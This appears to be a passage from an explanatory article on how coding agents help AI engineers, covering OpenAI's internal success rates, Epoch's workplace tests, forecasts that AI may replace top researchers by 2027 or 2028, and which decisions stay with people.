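Suppose that an experienced researcher needs 30 minutes to instruct the agent and check its work, while a less experienced one needs 60. In March, delegation would have saved time only for the experienced researcher. By October it would save time for both, so with better models, people who are less skilled at directing an agent can also benefit from using one. But the experienced researcher still saves 30 minutes more per task, even if both are equally likely to succeed.

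The improvement may not be entirely due to the models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures overstate the models' progress if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, and understate it if they assigned more ambitious tasks within each time band.

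Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks writing code to run models and serve them to users. One plausible reason is that monitoring a run mostly means looking for known warning signs, while code that serves models has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. The success rates don't show whether this is the cause.

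OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on those in METR's original test. A colleague's request may depend on an earlier conversation or an internal system that the agent knows nothing about, whereas a benchmark task must include everything needed to solve it.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers value agents highly without thinking they could replace the whole team.

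### Epoch's employee standard

Epoch AI judged models by the standards it applies to its own staff. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

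A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and found that none met the employee standard.

A score of 65% means that a model earned 65% of the points, not that it finished 65% of the tasks. A draft article that earns 13 of 20 points, for example, might lose the other seven for awkward sentences, which an editor can fix in half an hour, or for a wrong conclusion, which makes the article useless as it stands. The draft can save time in either case, but only if the editor can tell which kind of fault it has.

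Most of the tasks that Epoch describes aren't programming, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents write code. They are more relevant to the rest of an engineer's job, such as planning a project or explaining a result. They also cover only models available in one autumn. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed at every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

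### The case that the human advantage is temporary

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company will probably be able to replace its best human AI researchers with AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, any advantage experienced engineers have with agents may not last long.

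Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's assessment that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

They then extended several trends. If AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research to pursue, keeps improving in a straight line, it would be good enough to replace human researchers' by the end of 2027. A projection from researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These projections leave out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development further, so the actual dates could be earlier.

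The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all extend a recent period of unusually fast progress. That pace is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Researchers may also overestimate their own gains, as developers did in METR's first trial.

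The main disagreement is whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to judgment. In September, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The work on test design suggests that judgment is improving too, but from a lower level and at a rate nobody has measured well. Within a year, agents therefore seem likely to finish many more well-specified tasks alone, but much less likely to judge well which tasks are worth doing.

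### Which human contributions remain

The online shop's owner might ask an agent to halve its checkout page's loading time. The agent can measure the loading time after every change, so it needs little help from an engineer who knows how to speed up web pages. As agents become able to complete longer tasks, an engineer will also have less need to divide such a job into small steps. Stronger models are most clearly reducing the need for these two skills.

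Whether the shop should remove a slow page that recommends other books is a harder question. An agent could estimate the effect on sales, but the owner may care about recommending good books even if it costs money. An experienced engineer can help by pointing out that removing the page would improve the loading-time figures but make the shop worse. METR's and OpenAI's success rates don't show that agents can replace this judgment, though results on Epoch's and METR's harder tasks suggest they are getting closer.

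Some decisions stay with people because of responsibility or ownership rather than ability. In September, in an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI wrote that people still choose what it researches, judge which ideas and findings are worth following up, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. Better models could take over much of the judging. But the decision to release a system also depends on who is responsible for the consequences, so a company may leave it to people even if a model would choose better. Similarly, the shop's owner sets the rule for vouchers because the shop belongs to them.

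People can keep the final decision without examining the work. The developers in Hua's sample merged nearly all their own pull requests, usually within half an hour of opening them. They may have read the code carefully before that, but the data don't show whether they did.
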